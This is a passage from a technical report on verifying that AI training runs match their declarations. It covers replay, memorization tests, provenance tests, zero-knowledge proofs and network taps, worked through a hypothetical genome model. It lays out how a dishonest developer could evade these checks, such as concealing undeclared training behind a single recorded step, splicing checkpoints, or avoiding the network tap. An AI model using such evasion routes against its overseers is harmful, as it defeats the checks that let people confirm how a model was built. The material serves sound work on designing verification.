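A volunteer can feasibly repeat one training step, but not the whole run. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so a single H100 would need about 20 minutes to repeat it and more than three and a half years to repeat the run. A consumer device would be slower. Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check a few steps each until they have covered the whole run, but do not report how many steps outsiders have checked so far. Until the volunteers have finished, the hashes are a detailed and testable claim about how the model was trained.

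The main drawback is speed. On six machines with eight H100s each, PyTorch, the standard training software, processed 1.14 million tokens per second. The reproducible version processed 217,000, about a fifth as many. Hashing added about six seconds per step, which further reduced the speed to 169,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by doing it on the GPUs.

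They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison model trained with PyTorch. A genome developer would have to accept a similar slowdown and drop in quality, or wait for better software. RepOps is also proprietary, and a rival state would want to examine its source code before relying on it.

Exact replay adds much less overhead if the verifier has the same type of chip and the same software as the prover. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and every one matched exactly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure made training between 13% and 50% slower, depending on input length. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their result therefore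 does not show that a full pre-training run on thousands of chips would be as easy to repeat. An international inspectorate could keep a stock of matching chips, but a rival state might be unable to buy them or unwilling to trust them.

The genome run would be far larger than any training run that researchers have publicly made exactly repeatable. It would use about 560 times as much compute as Open-1B.

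### Choosing which steps to replay

As with records, the verifier should sample steps only after the prover has committed. In ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, the prover commits to a record of every step and seals the full set before anyone chooses the sample. The design then picks the sample by combining the seal with the next number from a public randomness service, so that neither side controls the choice. The prototype drew its random numbers locally instead.

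Let N be the number of steps, k the number of false ones and s the number that the verifier replays. The probability of catching at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every false step. For a run of 200 steps with 10 replayed, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5% chance of detection if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are.

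They also tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for 100 steps. They falsified the reported loss at one step and the reported size of the weight change at another, and skipped the update at a third. The verifier drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the prover had reported no change in the weights but the replay found one. Checking these eight steps required running 34, because the verifier could only start from checkpoints saved every five steps. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. In a separate test on a smaller model, the system also caught a prover that had swapped a batch of data, which is the closest of their tests to undeclared data.

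Xia and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of replays by concentrating on suspicious steps. They ranked the steps by the reported change in loss and the reported size of the weight change, and took most of the sample from the top 15%. This worked well when the prover had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. With a smaller model, it cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the prover had skipped updates, none of the false steps ranked in the top 15%, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling. The 49% and 67% savings are also optimistic, because the researchers used their knowledge of the false steps to set the sample sizes.

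The prover writes the reports that the ranking depends on. In one calculation, Xia and colleagues replaced the reports for the false steps with ordinary-looking values. The verifier then needed 92 replays for a 90% chance of drawing a false step, compared with 74 under random sampling. A verifier that expects the prover to falsify reports should therefore choose most of its sample at random.

### Replaying the genome run

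Suppose the genome run takes 500,000 steps, with 18 million tokens per batch, and the prover wants to train on 90 billion tokens of undeclared English. The chance of catching the prover depends on how it arranges those tokens across the steps.

| How the prover hides the text | False steps | Detection with 300 replays | Detection with 3,000 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 1% of every batch | 500,000 | 100% | 100% |
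| Replaces 5,000 whole batches | 5,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Hides 180 million tokens behind each of 500 steps | 500 | 26% | 95% |
| Hides all 90 billion tokens behind one step | 1 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Spreading the text thinly is the worst strategy for the prover, because it makes every step false and a single exact replay would expose the deception. The prover does best to concentrate the text by pausing after a recorded step, training on English for as long as it likes, and recording the result as if it came from the next step alone. Only a replay of that step would reveal the substitution, and random sampling will almost certainly miss it. Even 3,000 replays give well under the 5% chance of detection needed to deter a prover that stands to lose twenty times its gain.

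But such a step would change the weights far more than the steps around it, so the verifier should look for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and replay those as well. Choi and colleagues describe how a prover might disguise a jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, and how statistical tests of what the model has memorised can expose them. These tests take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, and the verifier can then settle doubtful cases by replaying them.

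The replays themselves take little compute. Three hundred steps are 0.06% of the run, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 3,000 steps are 0.6%. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could replay 3,000 steps in about nine days, or in six to seven weeks if reproducible software made the replay five times slower.

These figures assume that the prover hashed the state after every step and can supply the state from just before each sampled step. If it saved a full checkpoint only every 100 steps, it would have to rerun training from the last checkpoint before each sampled step. For 300 samples, that is about 15,000 steps, or 3% of the run. The 5,000 saved checkpoints would take up two petabytes.

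### Secrets, other chips and reinforcement learning

To replay a step, the verifier needs the weights, the data and the code, which are the prover's most valuable secrets. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, would have the prover disclose only hashes at first and later load the full transcript onto a secure cluster. Both sides trust this cluster, which has no outside connection and reports only whether the checks succeeded. Shavit concedes that maintaining clusters compatible with the prover's own may be quite difficult. Rival states would also have to agree on a source of chips that neither has tampered with.

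Replay checks only the computation in the transcript, so it would miss a second model or a later version trained on other chips. Shavit proposes having the chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and requiring the prover to produce a transcript that explains each hash. An undeclared run would then leave hashes with no matching transcript. This works only on chips the verifier knows about, so the design also needs a register of chip owners and physical inspections.

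Reinforcement learning weakens the defence against made-up data, because the prover can't derive the starting weights from attempts the model hasn't made yet. A verifier can still replay an update and confirm that the recorded attempts led to the recorded weights, but can't tell from this whether the model made those attempts or the prover wrote them.

In principle, the verifier could also regenerate the attempts from the recorded weights, the committed tasks and a fixed random seed. Both the model's outputs and the program that sets and scores the tasks would have to be exactly reproducible. Neither Open-1B nor ReplayAudit has tested this. It would be impossible for tasks that involve people, laboratory equipment or the live internet, because the verifier could not make them respond the same way again.

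## Statistical tests on saved checkpoints

A verifier can also test a series of checkpoints without repeating any training. It measures how well each checkpoint predicts samples of the declared data, and looks for the traces that training on those data would leave. This is practical for the whole run, whereas replay covers only a sample of steps. The verifier doesn't need chips that match the prover's, because small rounding differences hardly affect an average over thousands of records.

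### The memorization score

Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly fits the data it has just trained on better than other data of the same kind. To measure this, they compare the loss on a record d with the average loss on a validation set, which is data held out from training:

M(d, W) = average validation loss at W − loss on d at W

W is a checkpoint, and M is the memorization score. A positive score means that the model predicts the record better than it predicts unseen data. Some records are simply easier to predict than others, so the change between consecutive checkpoints is more informative than the score itself:

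ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

An easy record has a high score at both checkpoints, so ΔM stays near zero unless the model trained on that record in between.

Suppose the verifier in the genome example samples records that the prover claims to have used between checkpoints 699 and 700. With invented numbers, the averages for an honest run might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Loss on sampled records | M | ΔM |
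|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 | 1.200 | 1.201 | −0.001 | |
| 700 | 1.199 | 1.179 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 701 | 1.198 | 1.184 | 0.014 | −0.006 |

The score jumps at checkpoint 700 and then starts to decline. If the prover had trained on different data before checkpoint 700, the loss on the sampled records would have fallen only about as much as the validation loss, and ΔM would have been close to zero.

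Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, each segment of data scored highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on it. The pattern disappeared when they scored the checkpoints against a false data order. They found the same effect in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models whose exact data order is public. The effect was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, it had largely faded in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but was still clear in the model with 1 billion.

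The fading happens because later training partly overwrites what the model has memorized. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced memorized passages through the training of the Pythia models and found that the models forget heavily duplicated passages because other training data push the weights in conflicting directions.

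The comparison works best when the prover has shuffled the data. The records used before and after any checkpoint then come from the same distribution, so a consistent difference in loss must be due to the training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to build fair trials for membership tests. In earlier trials, the text a model had trained on often differed in other ways from the text it had not.

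The verifier computes losses on four samples per segment: the segment's own records at two checkpoints, some validation records, and some records from the rest of the run. If each sample is 1% of a segment, and computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training on the same record, the test takes 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the original run's compute. For the genome model that is 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute needed to replay 3,000 steps. A smaller sample may be enough, since Choi and colleagues could sometimes see the effect with 0.1% of the data. The test needs the weights but not the optimizer's averages, so each genome checkpoint shrinks from 400 gigabytes to 80.

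### Wrong order and omitted data

The verifier can turn the score into a formal test of the data order. It first estimates the median ΔM for records from the whole dataset at a given checkpoint. A record that supposedly came just before the checkpoint has a 50% chance of being above that median if the declared order is false, and a higher chance if it is true. With a false order, 70 or more of 100 sampled records would be above the median about 0.004% of the time. The verifier can pool results from all checkpoints, so it needs few records from each. Because the prover had to derive the order from the committed dataset, a match also links the checkpoints to that dataset.

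A prover might also leave out some of the declared data, either to exaggerate how much training it did or to make room for something else. Choi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the omitted share. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that separates the lowest 10% of validation records from the rest. If the model really trained on a segment, few of its records will fall below this value. Records that the prover skipped behave like validation records, so about 10% of them will. If the prover skipped a fraction κ of the segment, then

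share of the segment below the value ≥ κ × 10%

and so

κ ≤ λ = (share of the segment below the value) / 10%.

For example, if 0.5% of the sampled records fall below the value, then λ is 5%, and the prover omitted at most about 5% of the segment. If the prover omitted half of the segment, at least 5% of the sampled records should fall below the value, and λ would be 50% or more.

Choi and colleagues omitted 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in GPT-2 runs, and repeated the calculation with 20 random seeds. When calculated from 1% of the training data, the upper bound λ was tight for honest segments and distinguished them from segments with even small omissions. It also worked for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-parameter model. Because λ is only an upper bound, a high value does not prove that any data is missing, and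 the verifier should replay the segment to check.

### Spliced and interpolated runs

A prover that has trained a model on forbidden data could report the early checkpoints of a clean run followed by the late checkpoints of the forbidden one. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed much more across the switch than between other neighbouring checkpoints. Memorization scores for earlier segments, which fade gradually in an honest run, also dropped abruptly at the switch, because the second model had not trained on those segments at the declared time.

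The prover can try to disguise the jump with invented checkpoints that are weighted averages of the two models, such as 90% of the first and 10% of the second, then 80% and 20%. Choi and colleagues showed that a prover can choose these averages so that the validation loss looks normal throughout. But the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test, because no one had trained them on the declared segments. The prover could train each one briefly on its declared segment, but this would move the weights further and might show up in the distances between checkpoints.

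*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists memorization tests alongside replay as ways to confirm a training transcript.

### Undeclared additions

Memorization scores can't detect data added to the declared set, which is their main weakness for a carve-out. The verifier can only score records it has, and the declared records still produce the expected pattern because the prover did train on them.

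Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding data to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run, using either 50% more web text from the same source or 5% computer code from GitHub. In both cases the memorization scores looked the same as in an honest run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also ran this type of test against added data and found that it could not detect the additions reliably. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a way to audit outsourced training, notes more generally that evidence of memorization does not establish that a provider followed the declared process.

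The distance between checkpoints is more useful here. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Extra training usually moves the weights further, and both the web text and the code produced a visible spike in distance for the affected segment. Replaying that segment then confirmed that the reported weights did not match the declared data. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, adding about 3% more text to one segment in the middle of training was enough to produce a spike.

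A prover has several ways to avoid a spike. It can add data to every segment, which raises all the distances and leaves no outlier. The verifier then has to replay randomly chosen segments to learn the normal distance. The prover can also remove as much declared data as it adds, and hope that the omission is too small for the test above to detect. Or it can secretly lower the learning rate so that the weights move less, although Choi and colleagues did not test whether the model would still learn well. They concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

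How much this matters depends on how much data the prover wants to hide. Suppose the genome developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 5,000 segments of 1.8 billion tokens each. If it adds no more than 5% to any segment, it needs 1,000 segments to hide 90 billion tokens of English, and replaying 20 random segments would have about a 99% chance of catching it. Hiding only 900 million tokens takes 10 segments, and the same 20 replays would have about a 4% chance of catching it. Checkpoint tests combined with a few replays therefore protect fairly well against a large hidden language corpus, but poorly against a small, carefully chosen dataset, such as examples of how to carry out one dangerous task.

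The 5% figure is also uncertain. It comes from a small model trained on English web text with code mixed in, and mixing English into DNA data might change the weights more or less.

Liu and Sharma propose recording a compact summary of the weights at every step and replaying 1% of steps at random. To make the summary, the system projects the weights onto a few fixed directions and hashes the result. This made training at most 19% slower on a model with 2 billion parameters. It detected added data with near certainty when the data was spread evenly over the run. But if the prover hides all the extra training behind one recorded step, the system guarantees at most a 1% chance of catching it. The fast version also relies on a protected program on the prover's own machine and assumes that the prover can't tamper with it, which a rival state would not accept.

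### Testing whether one model descends from another

The order of the training data also leaves a faint trace in the finished model. Later training examples partly overwrite earlier ones, so a model tends to predict the later ones slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to test whether one language model was built from another.

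The tester takes a random sample of passages from the first model's training data and measures the probability the second model assigns to each. The tester ranks the passages once by this probability and once by their position in the first model's training, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Subtracting an unrelated model's scores for the same passages helps by removing differences that arise only because some passages are easier to predict.

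If the second model has no connection with the first run, it can't contain any information about that run's random shuffle. Any correlation must then be due to chance, and the tester can calculate the exact probability of one at least that strong, called the p-value. The p-value is valid for any data, provided that the first developer really shuffled them. Kuditipudi and colleagues mostly found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a p-value of about 16%, while a million give about 10⁻²³.

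The test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, another open family. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace also survived further training. A Pythia checkpoint from step 70,000 was still detectable 70,000 steps later, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶.

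The test also led Kuditipudi and colleagues to conclude that one model's training data was probably mislabeled. A widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters is labeled as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. Its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that version, but they correlated with the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

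Under a carve-out, this test could help check the claim about a run's starting point. If a "genome" run secretly began from Pythia, the resulting model might still predict Pythia's later training passages slightly better than its earlier ones. The verifier should test early checkpoints as well as the final model, since the trace fades with further training. After one OLMo model was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The genome run would involve 9 trillion tokens of a very different kind of data, and no one has shown that the trace would survive that.

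The tester must also know the data order of the suspected ancestor, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A negative result proves little, because the model may descend from some other run, or the trace may be too weak to detect.

To test the identity claim, the verifier could check the prover's deployed model for signs of the declared run's data order. This helps when the verifier can query the model but not inspect its weights. A match would show that the model came from the declared run or a later version of it, but not that the prover stopped training where it said it did.

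### Whether the tests work on scientific models

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models that train on each passage once or a few times. Scientific models often train repeatedly on a smaller dataset. For example, the protein models in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) trained for four complete passes over UniRef50, and a related model trained for eight passes over protein structures.

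Repeating the training data could weaken the tests. After the first epoch the model has seen every declared record, so each new encounter may cause a smaller jump. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the memorization of a repeated string starts at some epoch and then rises to a maximum. Once a record has reached its maximum, another pass can't raise its score. The validation loss may also start to rise, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports for every model size tried, given enough repetition. The memorization scores of all the training records would then rise together, and the most recent segment would stand out less.

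Existing results for training over several epochs are mildly encouraging. Choi and colleagues still saw the effect in a GPT-2 run with two epochs, but warn that the tests may need changes for models that make many passes over less data. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a very small model on children's stories for ten epochs, reshuffling the stories each time. They could detect from the final model the order used in many but not all of the earlier epochs.

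No published study appears to have run these tests on a series of checkpoints from a protein, genome or weather model. The closest evidence for genome models comes from Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*. They trained four models on 1,000 short DNA sequences and compared the results with 200 unseen ones. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A model that guesses equally among the four letters has a perplexity of 4. These are the results for sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*:

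| Model | Perplexity on training sequences | Perplexity on unseen sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Evo, 7 billion parameters | 2.55 | 3.86 |
| DNABERT-2, 117 million | 1.68 | 2.51 |
| SimpleDNALM, 12.9 million | 3.91 | 3.94 |
| HyenaDNA, 14.2 million | 30.23 | 14.95 |

Evo and DNABERT-2 fit their training sequences much better than unseen ones, as the memorization test requires. SimpleDNALM showed almost no gap, and HyenaDNA did worse on its training sequences. But HyenaDNA's perplexity was far above 4, which means it had learned the data badly, so its result is weak evidence about a competent model. The experiment also used a tiny dataset, which encourages memorization, so the gap would probably be much smaller in a run with 9 trillion tokens.

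Related records also complicate these tests. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) notes that models that predict how small molecules bind to proteins are more accurate on cases similar to their training data. Genomes and proteins have many close relatives, so a model may predict an unseen sequence well because it trained on a similar one. This would narrow the gap between training and validation records.

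This problem is worse for weather models, since the weather at noon closely resembles the weather an hour earlier. They also have little training data. All ten models listed in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) trained mainly on ERA5 data from about 1979 to some year between 2015 and 2020. At six-hour intervals, 36 years contain only about 52,600 snapshots of the atmosphere, so a long run has to repeat them many times. A verifier could hold out whole years for validation, but the climate in those years may differ from that of the training period.

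Such models show some signs of memorizing. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI climate models, did not allow carbon dioxide levels as an input. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a model can use it to tell the date and learn when individual events such as major El Niños occurred. *PARDIG* (2026), a model that estimates rainfall from satellite observations, scored better on its training years than on later ones, partly because it had memorized training examples. But *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found no sign that stable weather models copy past weather into their forecasts. That study compared the forecasts with the training data, so the models might still have a slightly lower loss on days they trained on.

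The verifier can calculate a memorization score with any loss that applies to single records, including the squared error that many weather models use. Some losses vary by chance. DNABERT-2 is trained to fill in randomly hidden letters, and some weather models are trained to remove random noise. For these models, the verifier would have to hide the same letters or add the same noise at both checkpoints, or the random variation could obscure a small change in the score.

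Researchers could fill much of this gap with modest hardware. *recAMPLIFY* (2026) trained its protein models on 210 billion tokens with eight H100s, and its training program reshuffled the data at every epoch. If researchers saved regular checkpoints and the data order from a similar run, they could try all of these tests on a real scientific model.

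## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

Replay and checkpoint tests both require someone other than the prover to load the weights, and a rival state may never get that access. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the prover does all the computing and sends the verifier a short mathematical certificate. Alternatively, with attested hardware, the chip that did the training signs a record of what it ran.

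### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A proof begins with a precise statement, which for a declared run might be "I know a dataset with this Merkle root, and running this program on it produces weights with this hash." The verifier sees the root, the program and the hash, but not the dataset or the weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, whatever it tries. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

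Soundness comes from random questions that the prover cannot predict. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic check on matrix multiplication, shows how this works. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

with semicolons separating the rows. The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. B × r is (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would have been (63, 145). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product.

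Practical systems run checks of this kind on committed numbers and mix in random values, so the verifier can confirm the result without seeing the numbers. Liang and colleagues calculate that a cheating prover would have less than one chance in 10³⁸ of passing their protocol. That figure assumes the software correctly translates the computation into equations. If a programmer leaves out a necessary equation, a prover may be able to prove a false claim, so both sides would have to review the software.

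A proof of training shows that a model was produced by running a stated procedure on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a type of decision-tree model, gives a similar formal definition. A proof of a property instead shows that a committed model has some property, such as a given loss on a test, however the prover trained it.

A proof of training would cover one model's starting point, its objective and the completeness of its data, but it would not show that the data match their description in the declaration. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that the existing literature assumes an authentic dataset, so a prover that forges or hand-picks its data falls outside the threat model. As with replay, inspectors would still need to sample the records.

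### Proofs of training so far

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved full training steps for a small image network. Liang and colleagues put Kaizen's proving time at 882 seconds, while Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited the same kind of network by replay in 6 seconds per step.

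Later work handles much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties each step to committed data and to a policy on which records the prover may use. The proof fails if the prover swaps in a forbidden record, skips an update or changes a setting. VeriLoRA (2026) handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table uses times collected by Liang and colleagues and by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The hardware differs between rows.

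| Year | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | The whole training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
| 2024 | Image network | 10 million | One step | 15 minutes |
| 2025 | Language model, LoRA only | Not reported | One step | 17 to 31 seconds |
| 2026 | Language models, LoRA only | 3 to 13 billion | One step | 2 to 4 minutes |

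Generating the 2026 proofs takes about a thousand times as long as running the training steps. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to the arithmetic. AI chips are built for fast, low-precision calculations, whereas proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, often 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this required allocating 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. One 80-gigabyte chip could manage this only because the software handled one layer at a time.

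If a full pre-training step had the same thousandfold overhead, proving 300 of the genome run's 500,000 steps would take 60% of the run's compute, and proving 3,000 would take six times the run's compute. Both figures are probably underestimates, because LoRA updates only a small part of the model.

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Freivalds' algorithm needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary training arithmetic rounds its results. The two sides of the comparison add numbers in different orders, so their totals would differ slightly and the check would reject an honest prover. Developers therefore convert the model to whole numbers before generating a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for proving how a model answered a question, but not for proving that a particular series of training steps took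 place.

### A design for full-size runs

A design published in June 2026 describes how to prove the actual floating-point operations in a large pre-training run. Like replay, it relies on sampling.

Before training, the prover publishes one hash covering the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the model and training procedure. The specification stays secret. The verifier then picks random records from the committed dataset. The prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. It can't prepare this step in advance because it can't predict which records the verifier will pick.

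At every training step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The prover publishes these roots in a chain, so it can't change them later. Once the chain is fixed, the verifier reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the verifier will check.

To answer a challenge, the prover loads the weights for that step, reruns it on its own chips, and gives the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks that the values match the published roots and recomputes the sampled numbers with the same rounding as the chips. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes but does not see the values.

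Sampling within a step saves most of the cost. In a model with 405 billion parameters, a single matrix product can have more than 33 million entries. If 1% of them are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random entries include none of the wrong ones is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

Proving all the matrix products in one step would take roughly 100,000 times as much work as proving the samples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even a sampled proof of one complete step at this scale would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost $14,000. They would therefore prove only about ten complete steps and mostly check single operations, at about $12 each. All the challenges together would cost $326,000 for a $100 million training run.

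The prover can also commit to limits in advance, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and each proof then shows that the running total is below the limit. Under a carve-out, the most useful limit would be on the content of the training data. The two sides would agree on a public program that classifies records, and the prover would prove that the share of suspicious records in a random sample is below a threshold. For the genome run, the program would need to recognise both ordinary text and text disguised as DNA.

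### What the network tap adds

The prover supplies all the hashes described so far, so it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened while using its chips for something else. The blueprint gets an independent record from a network tap, a device on the cables between servers that hashes the messages passing through. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover must show that the step's calculation would have produced messages that match the tap's hashes.

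The tap could expose a prover that trains on a large amount of undeclared text between two recorded steps, which is the trick replay is worst at detecting. Large runs exchange messages between servers at every step, so the extra training would produce more messages than the declared steps would. The verifier can detect the excess by counting messages, without any cryptography.

If the prover puts undeclared records into the declared steps instead, the verifier can ask it to prove that the inputs to random steps belong to the committed dataset. For a prover that trains on α times the declared data, the chance that Q such checks catch it is

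P = 1 − α^(−Q).

This assumes that the undeclared records take up a proportional share of the steps. If the run used twice the declared data, seven checks would give a 99% chance of detection. The 90 billion tokens of English in the genome example would make α 1.01, so the verifier would need 463 checks for the same chance. At $12 each, these would cost less than $6,000.

A prover could avoid the tap by keeping the extra training inside one server, since the tap monitors only traffic between servers. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a server with eight H100s could train the genome model on 90 billion tokens in about a month. Moving the new weights to the other servers would create unexplained traffic, but the prover might keep the weights on that one server as its secret model. As with replay, random sampling would almost certainly miss a single false step that created no extra traffic.

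The blueprint mixes a secret key, known to the tap and the prover, into the hashes so that the verifier can't guess the traffic and test its guesses against them. It has no defence yet against a prover that gains control of the tap. A weaker version puts the tap's software on a network card that the prover already owns, which would be easier to install but vulnerable to cheating by a well-resourced prover. In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues found proposals for using network cards to observe training traffic, but no published design that hashes or commits to a model's values as they pass through the card.

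### How far the blueprint is from working

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and take about 36 months to reach a deployable proof of concept. They contrast that overhead with a 500,000-fold estimate, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At the higher figure, proving one step of the genome run would take as much computation as the entire run. The two figures are for different levels of assurance, because the Peigné-Lefebvre design leaves most of the computation unproved.

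They have measured only one part of the overhead, the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable on matching chips. For a 7-billion-parameter language model on eight H100s, it was 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with inputs of 8,192. The genome example uses records of 8,192 tokens, so its slowdown would be near the higher figure. The overheads of hashing and proving are estimates. The test also did not cover a common way of splitting each layer across several chips, for which existing repeatable methods lose at least 64% of the communication speed.

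No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the changes to the weights, in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They also need a way to tell cheating from hardware faults. A training run as large as the one for Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model, could have between 100 and 1,000 undetected errors, and a prover might disguise deliberate changes as such faults.

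The basic design doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, traffic inside a server, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. It also rejects any operation that isn't on its list, which is built around the transformer, the standard language-model architecture. Many scientific models would need additions to that list. HyenaDNA, for example, uses long convolutions instead of the transformer's attention mechanism.

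### Testing a committed model on unseen text

Proving a property of the finished model takes far less computation because the proof doesn't have to cover any training. Liang and colleagues published zkLLMPoT for this purpose in October 2026. It doesn't prove which data or procedure produced the weights, although its name refers to proofs of training.

The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable results. The prover then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test passages, because a prover that knew the passages in advance could train the model to give the desired result on them. Finally, the prover runs the model on the passages and returns the result with a proof that it came from the committed weights.

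Suppose the genome model reads single bytes, so it can process English as well as DNA. A model that gives equal probability to all 256 bytes has a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5, while a good language model would score below 1 on ordinary English. The verifier could require a loss of at least 5, wait for the prover to commit to a model, and then choose passages from that morning's newspapers. If the prover returns a valid proof of a loss of 7, the verifier knows, without seeing the weights, that the committed model is bad at predicting those passages in that format.

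The verifier doesn't learn why the model is bad at predicting fresh English. The model may never have seen English, or the prover may have trained it on English in a different encoding. The prover may also have trained it to fail on ordinary text, in which case some fine-tuning could restore the ability. The test also wouldn't reveal other undeclared training, such as on computer code. The opposite result would be more informative, because a model that predicts fresh English well must have learned about English somewhere.

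The verifier also needs to know that the tested weights are the ones from the declared run. zkLLMPoT uses a different type of commitment from the hashes in a training transcript and tests a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. The prover would therefore need another proof that the two commitments refer to the same model.

Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof for a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the prover needs to do it only once. For a 13-billion-parameter model, generating the proof takes 131 seconds. The auditor can check any of these proofs in under half a second.

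Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing the main operations separately, on artificial data with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results according to how often each model uses each operation. The design covers language models that predict the next token, and it requires the auditor to know the model's architecture. The design could probably be adapted to a genome model of the same type, but a weather model would need new components.

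Similar proofs can help with the identity claim. A verifier could query the prover's deployed model and ask for a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. Generating these proofs has become much faster. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that takes about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100, and a newer one from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100.

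### Reports signed by the chip

Hardware attestation needs much less computing than zero-knowledge proofs because the chip does not prove that its arithmetic is correct. It signs a report of what it ran, and the verifier relies on that report being accurate. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites older systems that ran small image networks in protected hardware using 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal computing resources.

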